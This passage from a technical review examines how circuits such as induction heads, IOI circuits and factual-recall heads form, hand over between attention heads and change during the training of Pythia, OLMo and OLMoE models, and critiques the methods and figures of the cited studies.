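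This comparison uses the point when the first three induction heads appear, but the point when half of all heads are sinks. If three heads were enough for both, the gap would disappear in two of the models. OLMoE already had about nine sinks at its first checkpoint, and Pythia had 14 at the checkpoint where it first had three induction heads. OLMo would still show a gap, since its sinks were essentially absent at 52 billion tokens, made up 7.4% of heads at 117 billion and reached 70.3% at 264 billion. So the two kinds of head clearly spread at different rates, but only OLMo provides evidence that they start at different times.

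Xu attributes the contrast between OLMo's sudden jump and OLMoE's gradual rise to architecture, reasoning that both models were trained on the same web corpus, DCLM. This appears to be a mistake, since OLMo 1B was trained on a different corpus, Dolma 1.7, according to AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024). If Xu is right about OLMoE's corpus, the models differ in both data and architecture, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Mislabeling the corpus wouldn't change the dates Xu reports. According to AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints*, the institute has published many more early checkpoints for a later model, OLMo 2 1B. These should allow much more precise dating.

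### What sets the date of induction heads

Aoyama and Wilcox found that induction heads could form anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion tokens into training. To find out why, Aoyama and colleagues later trained small GPT-2-style models on 1 billion tokens of web text while varying batch size (the number of sequences the model processes before each weight update) and context length (the number of tokens in each sequence). The models had 50, 125 or 350 million parameters, and the team saved 30 checkpoints of each.

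The strongest induction head in each model was tracked by its average attention to the correct token in a repeated random sequence. Three straight lines were then fitted to the resulting curve, one each for the initial flat stretch, the rise and the final plateau. Emergence is dated to the point where the first two lines meet, which marks the start of the rise, so this date is earlier than one based on when heads become strong.

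After adding six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they had 35 models in which induction heads emerged. A simple formula fitted them well. If $B$ is the batch size and $C$ the context length, the number of updates $U$ and the number of tokens $N$ before emergence are

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad N = U B C = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before induction heads form by about 23%, since $2^{-0.37} \approx 0.77$. But each update uses twice as many tokens, so the total number of tokens rises by about 55%. Larger batches therefore make induction heads form earlier if training is measured in updates, but later if it is measured in tokens. The same is true of longer contexts.

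Model size made no significant difference to when circuits formed once the formula included batch size and context length. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 of the models and used it to predict formation times in the other seven. It accounted for 77% to 93% of the variation, depending on which seven they held out. They also trained the 50-million-parameter model from two more seeds in each of six configurations. Formation times within a configuration had a standard deviation of at most about 16%.

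For Pythia, where $B$ is 1,024 and $C$ is 2,048, the formula gives about 400 updates, or slightly over 0.8 billion tokens. This agrees with Xu's measurements of the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia 1B. That head's attention to B was still below the evenly spread level at 0.5 billion tokens and about four times that level at 1.1 billion, so the rise begins between those two points. Strong heads exist by 2.1 billion. The formula also explains why Pythia models of different sizes have such similar dates, since they all use the same batch size and context length. The agreement can only be approximate because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 256 and 512 or between 512 and 1,000. Differences between sizes of much less than a factor of two could go unnoticed.

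The same formula predicts that the rise in OLMo 1B starts at about 0.7 billion tokens, given the model's 4,096-token contexts and roughly 2.1 million tokens per update. Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out because this point comes before its first published checkpoint, so nobody has tested the prediction. Still, it is another reason to doubt that induction in that model begins at Xu's 23 billion tokens.

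The formula predicts when induction heads form, but whether they form at all depends on the training text. Induction heads are useful when pairs of tokens repeat. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on natural text, varying the proportion of training sequences that contained repeated pairs. With more repetition, induction heads strengthened faster and ended up stronger, but the point at which they began to strengthen did not change significantly.

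They then generated text in which they could control repetition more exactly. They set the frequency, which is how often a token that has already appeared comes up again, and what they call reliability, which is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A and the second E are followed by the same token as the first time, but the second B and the second F are not, so the reliability is 0.5.

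Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Models formed induction heads with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the two values swapped, even though both kinds of text contain the same number of repeated pairs. Copying what came last time is a poor strategy when most repeats are misleading. Near the boundary between success and failure, other properties of the text also mattered, such as whether a few tokens were much more common than the rest, as in natural language.

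### Do common skills come first?

The quantization hypothesis, from Michaud and colleagues, is a more general explanation of when circuits form. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, summarise it as the idea that a language model learns many separate skills, called quanta, each abruptly. The overall loss still falls smoothly because there are many skills and each lowers it only slightly. One skill that Michaud and colleagues identified in Pythia is continuing a numbered list. On this account, a model should learn a frequently used skill before a rare one, because learning it lowers the loss more.

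In Pythia, induction heads form before the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, or at least no later. This order is consistent with more widely useful skills forming earlier. Text repeats itself constantly, so induction is useful almost everywhere, while picking out the name that occurs only once helps in relatively few sentences. But an IOI circuit also uses induction heads as parts, so the order could be due to that dependency as much as to how common the skills are.

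Aoyama and colleagues tested this more directly with natural text. Making repetition more common sped up the rise but did not make it start earlier, which fits poorly with the idea that frequency explains when circuits form. Frequency also can't explain timing differences between models trained on the same data. For example, Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models learn to continue numbered lists earlier than smaller ones.

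### Is the date partly random?

Baherwani and colleagues used ten training runs, each from a different seed, at each of five Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They tested four abilities: copying a long string from earlier in the prompt, completing a word that had appeared earlier ("atten" with "tion"), continuing a numbered list, and IOI. They used a single prompt for each ability and counted it as acquired at the first checkpoint where the correct token was the model's most probable prediction.

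The timing varied widely between seeds. On the copying prompt, some of the small models never succeeded, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models succeeded earlier on average. In individual runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, but Pythia's checkpoints are far enough apart that such a jump could still have taken many hundreds of updates.

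To find out what had changed in the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the first checkpoint that succeeded and the one before it. An attention head's output is its attention pattern $S$, which determines how much it takes from each position, multiplied by the values $V$, the information available at those positions. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the prompt but gave one head the later checkpoint's pattern, so that its output changed from

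$$S_{\text{earlier}}\,V_{\text{earlier}} \quad\text{to}\quad S_{\text{later}}\,V_{\text{earlier}}$$

The rest of the model stayed the same. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by how much the change raised the probability of the correct token. They left out heads that were turning into attention sinks. They then replaced the patterns of the 16 highest-ranked heads together.

Once its heads attended to the right places, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance, so it could apparently already use the right information. On the copying prompt, the model needed both a head that had learned to attend to the previous token and one that had learned to attend to the token to copy. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning where to attend is what delays these abilities.

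That conclusion is plausible but unsurprising for prompts like these, because when the task is to copy a token, a pattern that points to that token already provides much of what the task requires. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the final test, which makes a large effect more likely. The experiment shows what the earlier checkpoint lacked, but can't explain why one run acquires the pattern much sooner than another.

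Baherwani and colleagues looked for an answer in small transformers trained on artificial tasks. In one task, the model received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each depending on three particular input bits. The loss stayed flat for long stretches, then dropped suddenly whenever attention heads learned to attend to the right positions for another output bit. When the researchers biased the heads towards those positions from the start, the flat stretches disappeared. Models with more heads learned better, and the researchers suspect that each head is a separate chance to find the pattern. That could explain why larger models tend to form circuits earlier. Pythia-1b would be a useful test of this explanation because it has fewer heads than Pythia-160m. The researchers caution that their tasks involve fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to find its target by content.

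On a second artificial task, longer contexts made learning much slower, which seems to contradict Aoyama and colleagues' formula. They discuss a similar discrepancy with other work on artificial data. A longer context makes the right token harder to find, but in natural language it also provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs. In their experiments, these benefits outweighed the added difficulty.

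### How regular timing and random timing fit together

The larger disagreement is over whether circuits form at regular times regardless of model size, or at random times that tend to be earlier in larger models. The model sizes tested explain much of this disagreement. Tigges and colleagues found that increasing model size stops helping only above a certain point, which for IOI was about 410 million parameters. Baherwani and colleagues tested no models larger than that. Both groups found that Pythia-410m tends to learn IOI sooner than Pythia-160m.

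The measures also differ. Tigges and colleagues checked only whether the model preferred "Mary" to "John", averaging over 70 IOI prompts. Baherwani and colleagues used one prompt and required "Mary" to be the most probable of all tokens. A model that gives "her" a probability of 30%, "Mary" 25% and "John" 2% has a logit difference of about 2.5 between the two names, so it clearly succeeds by the first measure but fails by the second. Baherwani and colleagues report that even at about the size of GPT-2 small, most seeds often fail their IOI test, whereas Pythia-160m learns the task in Tigges and colleagues' study.

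Testing on one prompt also adds variation. Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts on the same models and found a different formation date for each. In Pythia-410m, the sets of 16 important heads for two prompts had an average overlap of 0.23, well above the 0.05 expected by chance but far from complete. Averaging over many prompts would smooth out much of this variation.

The findings are easiest to reconcile for induction. Aoyama and colleagues measured when an attention score began to rise and found that the timing was regular across seeds and model sizes. Accuracy on repeated random sequences rose slightly later, but model size still had no effect on the timing. Baherwani and colleagues found that even small models learned a short repetition prompt early; of their four prompts, it is the closest to this accuracy test. Models learned their long copying prompt at widely scattered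 times. A model can have working induction heads long before it copies every string correctly, so the heads can form at regular times even if models learn particular prompts at random times.

The conflict over IOI is unresolved, since both groups studied the same task in models of the same family. Tigges and colleagues had only one seed at each size, so they could not measure variation between seeds, and their range of 2 to 8 billion tokens for name-mover heads could be narrower than the range across many runs. Scoring all ten seeds with Tigges and colleagues' 70 prompts and logit difference metric would show how much of the randomness comes from IOI itself and how much from using a single prompt.

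## Does the algorithm survive when its attention heads change?

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm survives in the IOI circuit, because its algorithm is the best understood of the four tasks' algorithms. They worked out the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160m using Wang and colleagues' procedure, then measured how much each step of the algorithm contributed at every checkpoint after the circuit formed.

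### The steps in Pythia-160m

The circuit in Pythia-160m follows the same steps as the one in GPT-2 small. Induction heads detect the repeated "John", S-inhibition heads steer the name-movers away from it, and the name-movers copy "Mary". Copy-suppression heads also write directly to the logits, but they lower the score of "John" and don't depend on the S-inhibition heads.

Unlike the circuit in GPT-2 small, the one in Pythia-160m doesn't use duplicate-token heads. Its copy-suppression heads help with the task, whereas L10 H7 in GPT-2 small lowers the correct name's score. Tigges and colleagues explain that Pythia already strongly predicts both names by the time the signal reaches these heads, which then push down whichever name occurs more often.

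In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that, at the end of a sentence that repeats the name "John", head L8 H9 in Pythia-160m places 93% of its attention on the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. When they replaced the head's output with an average, the logit difference, originally 3.79, fell by 2.66.

Slightly larger Pythia models also contain heads that do the opposite. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the two heads with the highest copy-suppression scores in each of six models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that these heads lowered the correct name's logit. In Pythia-410m, they reduced the logit difference by about 1.1. The two findings may concern different heads, since Tigges and colleagues describe keeping only heads whose removal makes the model worse at IOI, which would exclude a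 head that lowers the logit for "Mary".

### Two handovers

Head (4, 6) in Pythia-160m becomes a name-mover after about 4 billion training tokens. At about 30 billion tokens, a tenth of the way through training, it suddenly stops copying names. The model's IOI performance doesn't fall, and Tigges and colleagues report that other heads take over from heads that lose their function.

The other example comes from the Greater-Than task. For most of training, the main successor head is (5, 9). Towards the end, it loses this behaviour while (11, 0) becomes a stronger successor head, and performance again stays level.

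The second handover must have changed more than the identity of one head. Head (11, 0) is in the last layer, and Pythia models run a layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so only the final conversion to logits comes after it. It can therefore affect the prediction only directly, while head (5, 9) could also affect it through the six later layers. The role score is the same for both because it measures only whether a head raises "12" when it reads "11", not where that output goes.

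Successor behaviour also declined overall in many of the models' Greater-Than circuits, although performance did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have performed this function, each with a larger effect. Alternatively, the models may have come to rely less on successor heads. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it tested whether the algorithm persisted only for IOI.

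Handovers like these also occur outside Pythia-160m. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes one in Pythia-1b. L15 H7 and L15 H2 at first account for nearly all of the attention heads' contribution to subject-verb agreement, but by step 18,000 L13 H7 has become the most important head. Xu found that induction heads also change during training while the induction function persists.

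### Three ratios, one for each step

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the IOI algorithm survived changes in its attention heads. They divided the algorithm into three links and used path patching to measure, for each link, how much of the influence on a given part of the circuit came from the heads that should influence it under the algorithm.

| Link | Where the influence arrives | Numerator: effect of | Denominator: effect of |
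|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | the logits | name-mover and copy-suppression heads | all heads |
| Choosing the name | the name-mover heads | S-inhibition heads | all heads that feed the name-movers |
| Detecting the repeat | the S-inhibition heads | induction and duplicate-token heads | all heads that feed the S-inhibition heads |

For the second link, the researchers replace one earlier head's output with its output on the swapped prompt, but let the change reach the logits only through the name-movers. They take the resulting change in the logit difference as that head's effect.

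In their appendix, Tigges and colleagues add up the absolute sizes of these effects. If $e(h \to R)$ is the effect of head $h$ through the receiving part $R$, and $K$ is the set of heads with the expected role, the ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_{h \in K} |e(h \to R)|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |e(h \to R)|}$$

Suppose that, for the first link, two name-movers have direct effects of 1.6 and 0.8 logits and a copy-suppression head has an effect of 0.4. Three heads that fit neither role have effects of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3. The ratio is 2.8/3.8, or 74%. The last head works against the right answer, but it still adds 0.3 to the denominator, so it doesn't cancel out the effects of the other unclassified heads.

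If the strongest name-mover stops copying names and a different head starts copying them with the same effect of 1.6, the ratio stays at 74%. If heads with some other function supply the 1.6 instead, the numerator falls to 1.2 and the ratio to 32%. The ratio therefore depends on the roles that heads play, regardless of which heads play them.

In the real models, which ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Tigges and colleagues saw no abrupt shift in any of the three ratios once the circuit had formed. The ratios were generally above 50%, and the ratio for writing the answer was above 70%. When head (4, 6) stopped copying names in Pythia-160m, the ratios did not drop. They conclude that the model replaced the head but kept the algorithm.

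### How much the ratios can rule out

The way heads were selected biases the results towards this conclusion. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues searched again for heads that performed each role, so they were likely to find some. Their thresholds were also low. A head needed a copy score of only 10% to count as a name-mover, while Wang and colleagues report that an average head in GPT-2 small scores below 20%. To count as an induction head in the third ratio, a head needed only to score above average and pass a manual check. Tigges and colleagues chose S-inhibition heads partly for their effect on the name-movers, which the second ratio also measures.

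Some reselection is unavoidable, however, because an algorithm defined by roles can move to any head. The role score also only determines which heads count in the numerator. How much they add depends on their measured effect, and every other head stays in the denominator. If the model had stopped copying names and found "Mary" in another way, a few weak copiers would not have kept the ratio above 70%. Low thresholds therefore more likely raised the ratios at all checkpoints than made a changing ratio look flat. Assigning the role labels to random heads would show how high the ratios are by chance.

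A second limitation is that the ratios test for only one known algorithm. A ratio of 50% leaves half the influence on that link unexplained, and a different procedure could account for it. Other procedures for IOI exist. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer, two-head model that perfectly solves a symbolic version of the task. No head in a one-layer model can pass information to a later one, so this model can't be using Pythia's three-step chain.

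The known heads' share should have fallen if a second procedure had gradually taken over in Pythia, but it did not. The mechanisms behind the unexplained share could still have changed while its size stayed the same. The ratios' denominators also include only attention heads, so a growing contribution from the MLPs would not show up. The steady ratios therefore show that the known algorithm kept its share of the heads' influence, but not that the model's whole way of solving the task stayed the same.

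The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position. A shift between these signals is less of a concern, because Tigges and colleagues counted a head as an S-inhibition head only if removing its position signal, with the name signal left intact, misdirected the name-movers. If the heads had switched entirely to the name signal, the second ratio would have fallen, but a partial switch could have gone unnoticed.

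The ratios also begin only once every type of head is present. This is reasonable, since there is no algorithm to test before then, but it excludes a stage in which Dahiya and Blondin found that Pythia models prefer the wrong name. At step 2,000, or 4.2 billion tokens, Pythia-160m favours "Mary" over "John" on only 32% of prompts, even though its predictions of ordinary text are steadily improving. They saw the same dip in all nine of the other Pythia-160m training runs they examined.

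At that point a group of heads was already copying the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the logit difference rose by 0.80. When they replaced the information these heads received at the first "John" with that of another name, the heads' output followed the new name. L8 H9, which later suppresses "John", was almost inactive and placed less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". A thousand steps later it placed 85% there, and the model was recovering.

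They then gave the step-2,000 model the fully trained weights of L8 H9 and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value. So the parts of the algorithm developed at different times, and copying hurt performance before the model had learned which name to suppress.

This early stage also exposes a weakness in the copy score. The score doesn't depend on which name a head attends to, so a head that copies "John" can score as well as one that copies "Mary". Head (4, 6) becomes a name-mover at about the time the model performs worst, and its copying may not have helped at first. The ratios therefore need the second requirement, that removing a head makes performance worse.

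The small number of prompts matters less. Tigges and colleagues used 70 and report that larger sets did not give significantly better results. As long as the prompts stay the same across checkpoints, a sudden change in a ratio must come from the model. Seventy prompts might miss a slow drift of a few percentage points, but probably not the loss of a whole step of the algorithm. But the prompts come from a few sentence templates, and the circuit could work differently on less regular sentences.

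### Could self-repair explain the handovers?

In self-repair, later components partly compensate for one that a researcher has removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this for whole attention layers and reports it even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backup components. Tigges and colleagues thought self-repair might help keep performance steady when heads change, but did not test this.

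Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in many models, including Pythia-160m, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Possibly 30% of it came from the normalisation that rescales the residual stream before the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the normalisation amplifies what remains.

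Self-repair happens within a single run of the model, with the weights fixed, whereas a handover happens through changes to the weights. Self-repair could still make a handover easier. If (4, 6) began to weaken and another head immediately compensated, the loss would hardly rise, so training would do little to restore (4, 6). The other head could then become the one that normally does the job.

The backup name-movers in GPT-2 small could fill this role. Because they do little in an intact model, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looked for them by ranking each head by how much more damage its ablation did after the three main name-movers were ablated. This method ranked a backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time. EAP-IG on the intact model did so 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

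Tigges and colleagues extracted their circuits with EAP-IG, which could have left out a backup head that had long been able to copy names. That head would then seem to appear only when an active head failed.

Not all self-repair involves a spare head. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair comes from counterweights, components that always oppose a signal. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, so the output falls by less than expected. In four models performing a factual task, they found that 68 of 81 downstream directions responded in fixed proportion to the signal. Such a response can oppose or reinforce the signal, so not all 68 are necessarily counterweights. A counterweight would reduce the effect of losing a name-mover but couldn't take over its copying.

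The same effect accounts for much of the repair that Gupta and colleagues measured on IOI. They removed heads that together contributed 0.5 logits towards the correct name. In Pythia-410m, the logit difference did not fall, largely because the heads that normally lower the correct name had less to suppress. In Pythia-12b, it fell by about 0.38. If the suppression heads in Pythia-160m mainly lower the wrong name, as Tigges and colleagues found, this source of repair would be weaker there.

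Self-repair is also doubtful as a general explanation because larger models repair less, yet Tigges and colleagues found that larger models' circuits were, if anything, more stable during training. Larger circuits contain more heads with the same role, so losing one may matter less even without repair. But Gupta and colleagues measured repair only in fully trained models, and repair could have been stronger earlier in training.

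Few studies have followed self-repair through training. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) tracks how it emerges in toy models. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that the repair of one name-mover, L9 H9, increased as a model was fine-tuned on IOI prompts. The paper's hypothesis is that fine-tuning created more backup heads. Training on IOI rewards extra name-movers much more directly than pretraining does.

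The published Pythia-160m checkpoints would allow a direct test. A researcher could ablate (4, 6) at about 20 billion tokens, while it still copies names, and use Gong and colleagues' method to see which heads become more important. If the same heads take over the copying after 30 billion tokens, that would support self-repair as part of the explanation. Only heads in layer 5 or later can respond to the loss of a head in layer 4, so any replacement in layer 4 or earlier must have learned the role in some other way.

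## Which heads leave a circuit, and what do they do next?

Heads (4, 6) and (5, 9) in Pythia-160m both stop performing their original function during training. To measure how common such changes are across whole circuits, Tigges and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to compare each circuit's nodes at different checkpoints.

### Turnover in the Pythia circuits

Tigges and colleagues found that circuits in larger models keep more of their nodes as training continues. These circuits have higher smoothed similarity scores on average, with fewer sharp drops. The scores fluctuate most in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m.

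Circuit size could explain part of this. The correlation between model size and the average number of nodes in a circuit ranges from 0.6 for Gendered-Pronoun to 0.9 for Greater-Than. If one node replaces another in a 20-node circuit, the old and new circuits have a similarity of 19/21, or 0.90. The same replacement in a 100-node circuit gives 99/101, or 0.98. Larger models could therefore swap as many heads as smaller ones and still appear more stable.

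The Gendered-Pronoun circuit changes substantially late in training, so turnover doesn't always decrease over time. This task depends mainly on MLPs, but most of a model's nodes are attention heads, so the nodes that enter and leave the circuit may be heads that contribute little.

Tigges and colleagues compared the circuit at each checkpoint with the final one and found that the similarity rose overall but fluctuated during training. They interpret the fluctuations as heads entering and leaving the circuit at every checkpoint, and the rise as a slow drift towards the final circuit. Some of the fluctuations probably come from the extraction method, which can give noticeably different circuits for the same checkpoint. A weighted comparison of edges gave a much smoother curve, which suggests that many of the changes involve unimportant connections.

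The rise doesn't show that the circuits are settling either. A circuit with one random node replaced at every checkpoint would also become more similar to its final version, because fewer replacements would remain. Evidence of settling would have to include a fall in the replacement rate itself.

### Turnover among induction heads

Xu's study of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE measures turnover without extracting circuits. It applies the same 50× threshold to every head at each checkpoint, so whether a head qualifies as an induction head doesn't depend on how the others rank. Xu compared the heads that qualified at formation (the first sampled checkpoint where any head did) with those that qualified at the end of training. The overlap was 0.33 in both Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

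Yet Xu also found that about two-thirds of the final heads were already present after 0.3% of training in OLMo, 0.8% in OLMoE and 2% in Pythia. Both findings can be true because the second measures recall, which ignores heads that later leave. Xu's figures imply the following head counts.

| Model | Heads at formation | Of these, stayed | Left | Joined later | Final heads | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
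| Pythia 1B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

At formation, Pythia's circuit contains two of its three final heads, so recall is 67%. It also contains three heads that will later leave, and the third final head has yet to join. The formation and final circuits therefore share only two of the six heads found in either.

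OLMo has the same overlap as Pythia for a different reason. Its circuit lost no heads and grew from one to three. The starting count of one is uncertain, because Xu dates formation in OLMo to about 10 billion tokens but elsewhere lists two of the three final heads as present by then. If the circuit had two heads at formation, the overlap would be 0.67.

These circuits are so small that a single head can change the overlap a lot. L12 H8, one of the heads that joined OLMo's circuit late, finished at 56×. If it had finished at 49×, the overlap would have been 1/2. In Pythia, L5 H7 fell from 164× to roughly the threshold. If it had stayed just above, the overlap would have been 3/6. The threshold also matters. In the companion paper on the method, Xu counts three induction heads in the finished Pythia 1B at 50× but six at 30×. Across thresholds from 30× to 100×, the overlap in the three models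 ranged from 0.2 to 0.5.

The changes in some heads are much too large to be threshold effects. OLMoE's two strongest induction heads at formation, L7 H15 and L6 H1, fell from 165× and 156× to 3× and 1×. L9 H8 in the same model rose from 25× to 165×, and L7 H0 in Pythia failed the test at formation but later scored 113×. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that some heads in Pythia-160m also lost much of their induction score while others gained. In Pythia-14m, the scores changed by at most about 0.1 and mostly in the same direction.

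Other types of head behave differently. Between formation and the end of training, the number of attention sinks (heads that attend mainly to the first token) grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. Xu found no head that became a sink and later stopped being one. Among heads that attend to their own position, turnover was highest in OLMoE, where 22 left and 29 joined, raising the total from 37 to 44. Fewer than ten left in the other two models. Xu concludes that turnover affects heads with specialised functions but not sinks. Another training run of the same model might lose different heads or a different number of them.

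### Sinks and duplicate detectors

A head that no longer attends like an induction head could still help the model complete repeated sequences. To check, Xu ablated the heads that had left, both at formation and at the end of training, and measured the change in accuracy. For comparison, Xu also ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, repeating the draw four to eight times. The result is a z-score,

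$$z = \frac{\Delta - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in accuracy from ablating the chosen heads, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the changes from the random ones. A strongly negative score means that the chosen heads matter more than their neighbours.

All three heads that left Pythia's induction circuit became attention sinks. When the circuit formed, ablating them together lowered accuracy on the induction task by 10.2 percentage points. At the end of training, ablating them raised it by 0.3 points (z = +1.0), about the same effect as ablating random heads.

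In OLMoE, the result depended on what each head had turned into.

| Head in OLMoE | Induction score, formation to end | Function at the end | Change in accuracy when ablated at the end | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L6 H1 | 156× to 1× | detects duplicates (226×) | −3.1 points | −5.5 |
| L10 H2 | 59× to 20× | attention sink (585×) | −0.3 points | −1.1 |
| L3 H15 | never above 1× | detects duplicates (181×) | −3.2 points | −5.6 |

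The fully trained OLMoE correctly completes only 96 of these 2,000 sequences (4.8%). Without L6 H1 it loses about 62 of the 96, and without L10 H2 it loses about six.

L10 H2's score of 585× doesn't fit Xu's printed definition. If evenly spread attention over about 255 positions counts as 1×, a head that put all its attention on one token would score only about 255×. Xu must have calculated the baseline differently. The scores are useful for comparing heads, but they don't translate reliably into shares of attention.

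L6 H1 used to attend from the second A to B, the token that followed the first A, but it now attends to the first A itself. Xu argues that finding the earlier A is one of the steps of induction, so L6 H1 has taken a different role in the same circuit. The screen measures only attention to B, so it can't detect this change. L3 H15 supports the argument, since it was never an induction head but matters just as much.

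In OLMoE, ablating the three heads that left the circuit lowers accuracy by 4.0 points, and ablating the heads that joined later lowers it by 4.3. These drops add up to 8.3 points, but the model has only 4.8 points to lose. The two groups therefore can't be separate routes to the answer, each responsible for its own share of the correct completions. The overlap is consistent with the groups carrying out successive steps, since breaking either step would stop the whole procedure.

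Still, in the standard account of induction, the induction head uses a previous-token head's output to determine where to attend, and duplicate detection isn't required. Xu's ablations show that accuracy depends on L6 H1, but not that the induction heads use its output. Three of OLMoE's four final induction heads are in later layers than L6 H1, so path patching from L6 H1 to those three would directly test whether they use its output.

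Only OLMoE provides evidence that duplicate detectors still matter after leaving the induction screen. All the heads that left in Pythia became sinks, and no heads left in OLMo. L7 H15 in OLMoE also became a duplicate detector, but Xu gives no separate ablation result for it. Xu therefore doesn't claim that this outcome is specific to mixture-of-experts models.

L10 H2 may never have mattered much, which also weakens the contrast with L6 H1. It was a much weaker induction head to begin with, and Xu did not ablate it alone at formation. The Pythia results are better evidence that heads stop mattering when they become sinks, because Xu tested the same three heads at both points.

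Whether a head looks like a sink can depend on the text. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that induction heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models look like pure sinks on ordinary text but attend to the matching token when a passage repeats. Xu measured attention at the second A, where an induction head should respond, so Xu's labels are unlikely to be wrong for this reason. But only one token repeats in Xu's sequences, so a head that responds only to longer repeats could still be mislabeled as a sink.

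Xu concludes that the heads behind induction change while the ability itself stays stable, but the ablation results cast some doubt on that stability. Removing three heads from Pythia at formation lowered its score by 10.2 percentage points, so the model must have been completing at least 10.2% of the sequences. By the end of training it completed 4.05%. The same reasoning gives at least 10.3% for OLMoE at formation, compared with 4.8% at the end. Both models got worse at this test as their heads changed. They may not have got worse at induction in ordinary text, since the test uses random tokens with a single repeat, which are an unusual input. But the results can't show that the new heads perform induction as well as the old ones.

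### Factual recall in OLMo-7B

Factual recall can draw on hundreds of heads, whereas induction involves only a handful. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi et al., 2025) tracked factual recall through the training of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. The study used 40 snapshots, taken about every 21 billion tokens from 20 billion to 838 billion, plus the final model at 2,731 billion.

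Hakimi and colleagues used prompts covering 160 facts in ten relations. For example, "Canada has the capital city of" calls for "Ottawa". The model got 80% of answers such as cities, countries and languages right by 104 billion tokens, but took until 293 billion to do the same for names of authors, directors and chief executives. The study included only facts that the final model answers correctly with a probability above 75%, so it can't show what happened to heads that supported facts the model answered correctly earlier in training but not at the end.

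Hakimi and colleagues used information flow routes, a method from Ferrando and Voita, to find the components behind each prediction. The method starts at the predicted token and works backwards through the network. At each step, it scores how much each earlier component contributes to the vector it feeds into, and keeps only the contributions above a threshold. It needs no corrupted prompts or ablations, so it is fast enough to run on 40 snapshots of a large model. Hakimi and colleagues add that it avoids self-repair, since nothing is removed. However, a component can contribute a lot to a vector without the answer depending on it, and only an intervention would reveal that.

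They then sorted components by how broadly each one took part. Let $c_{ft}$ be 1 if a component belongs to the circuit for token $t$ of fact $f$, and 0 otherwise. Its score for a role is

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\frac{1}{|T_f|}\sum_{t \in T_f} c_{ft}$$

where $F$ is a set of facts and $T_f$ a set of tokens in the sentence for fact $f$. Each role uses a different choice of facts and tokens. An attention head needs a score above 0.1, and if it qualifies for several roles, it gets the broadest.

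| Role | Facts averaged over | Tokens counted | Heads, first snapshot to end | Chance of keeping the role until the next snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | all | all | 94 to 233 | 95% |
| Entity | all | subject and answer | 0 to 13 | 45% |
| Relation-answer | one relation | answer | 8 to 78 | 72% |
| Fact-answer | one fact | answer | 11 to 99 | 48% |
| None | – | – | 911 to 601 | 96% |

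Most active heads had a general role at first, and specialised heads became common later. The general heads lasted longest. About half of the fact-answer heads lost their role by the next snapshot, with 29% dropping out of the circuits and 21% becoming relation-answer heads. Heads in layers 10 to 18 changed roles less often than those in earlier or later layers.

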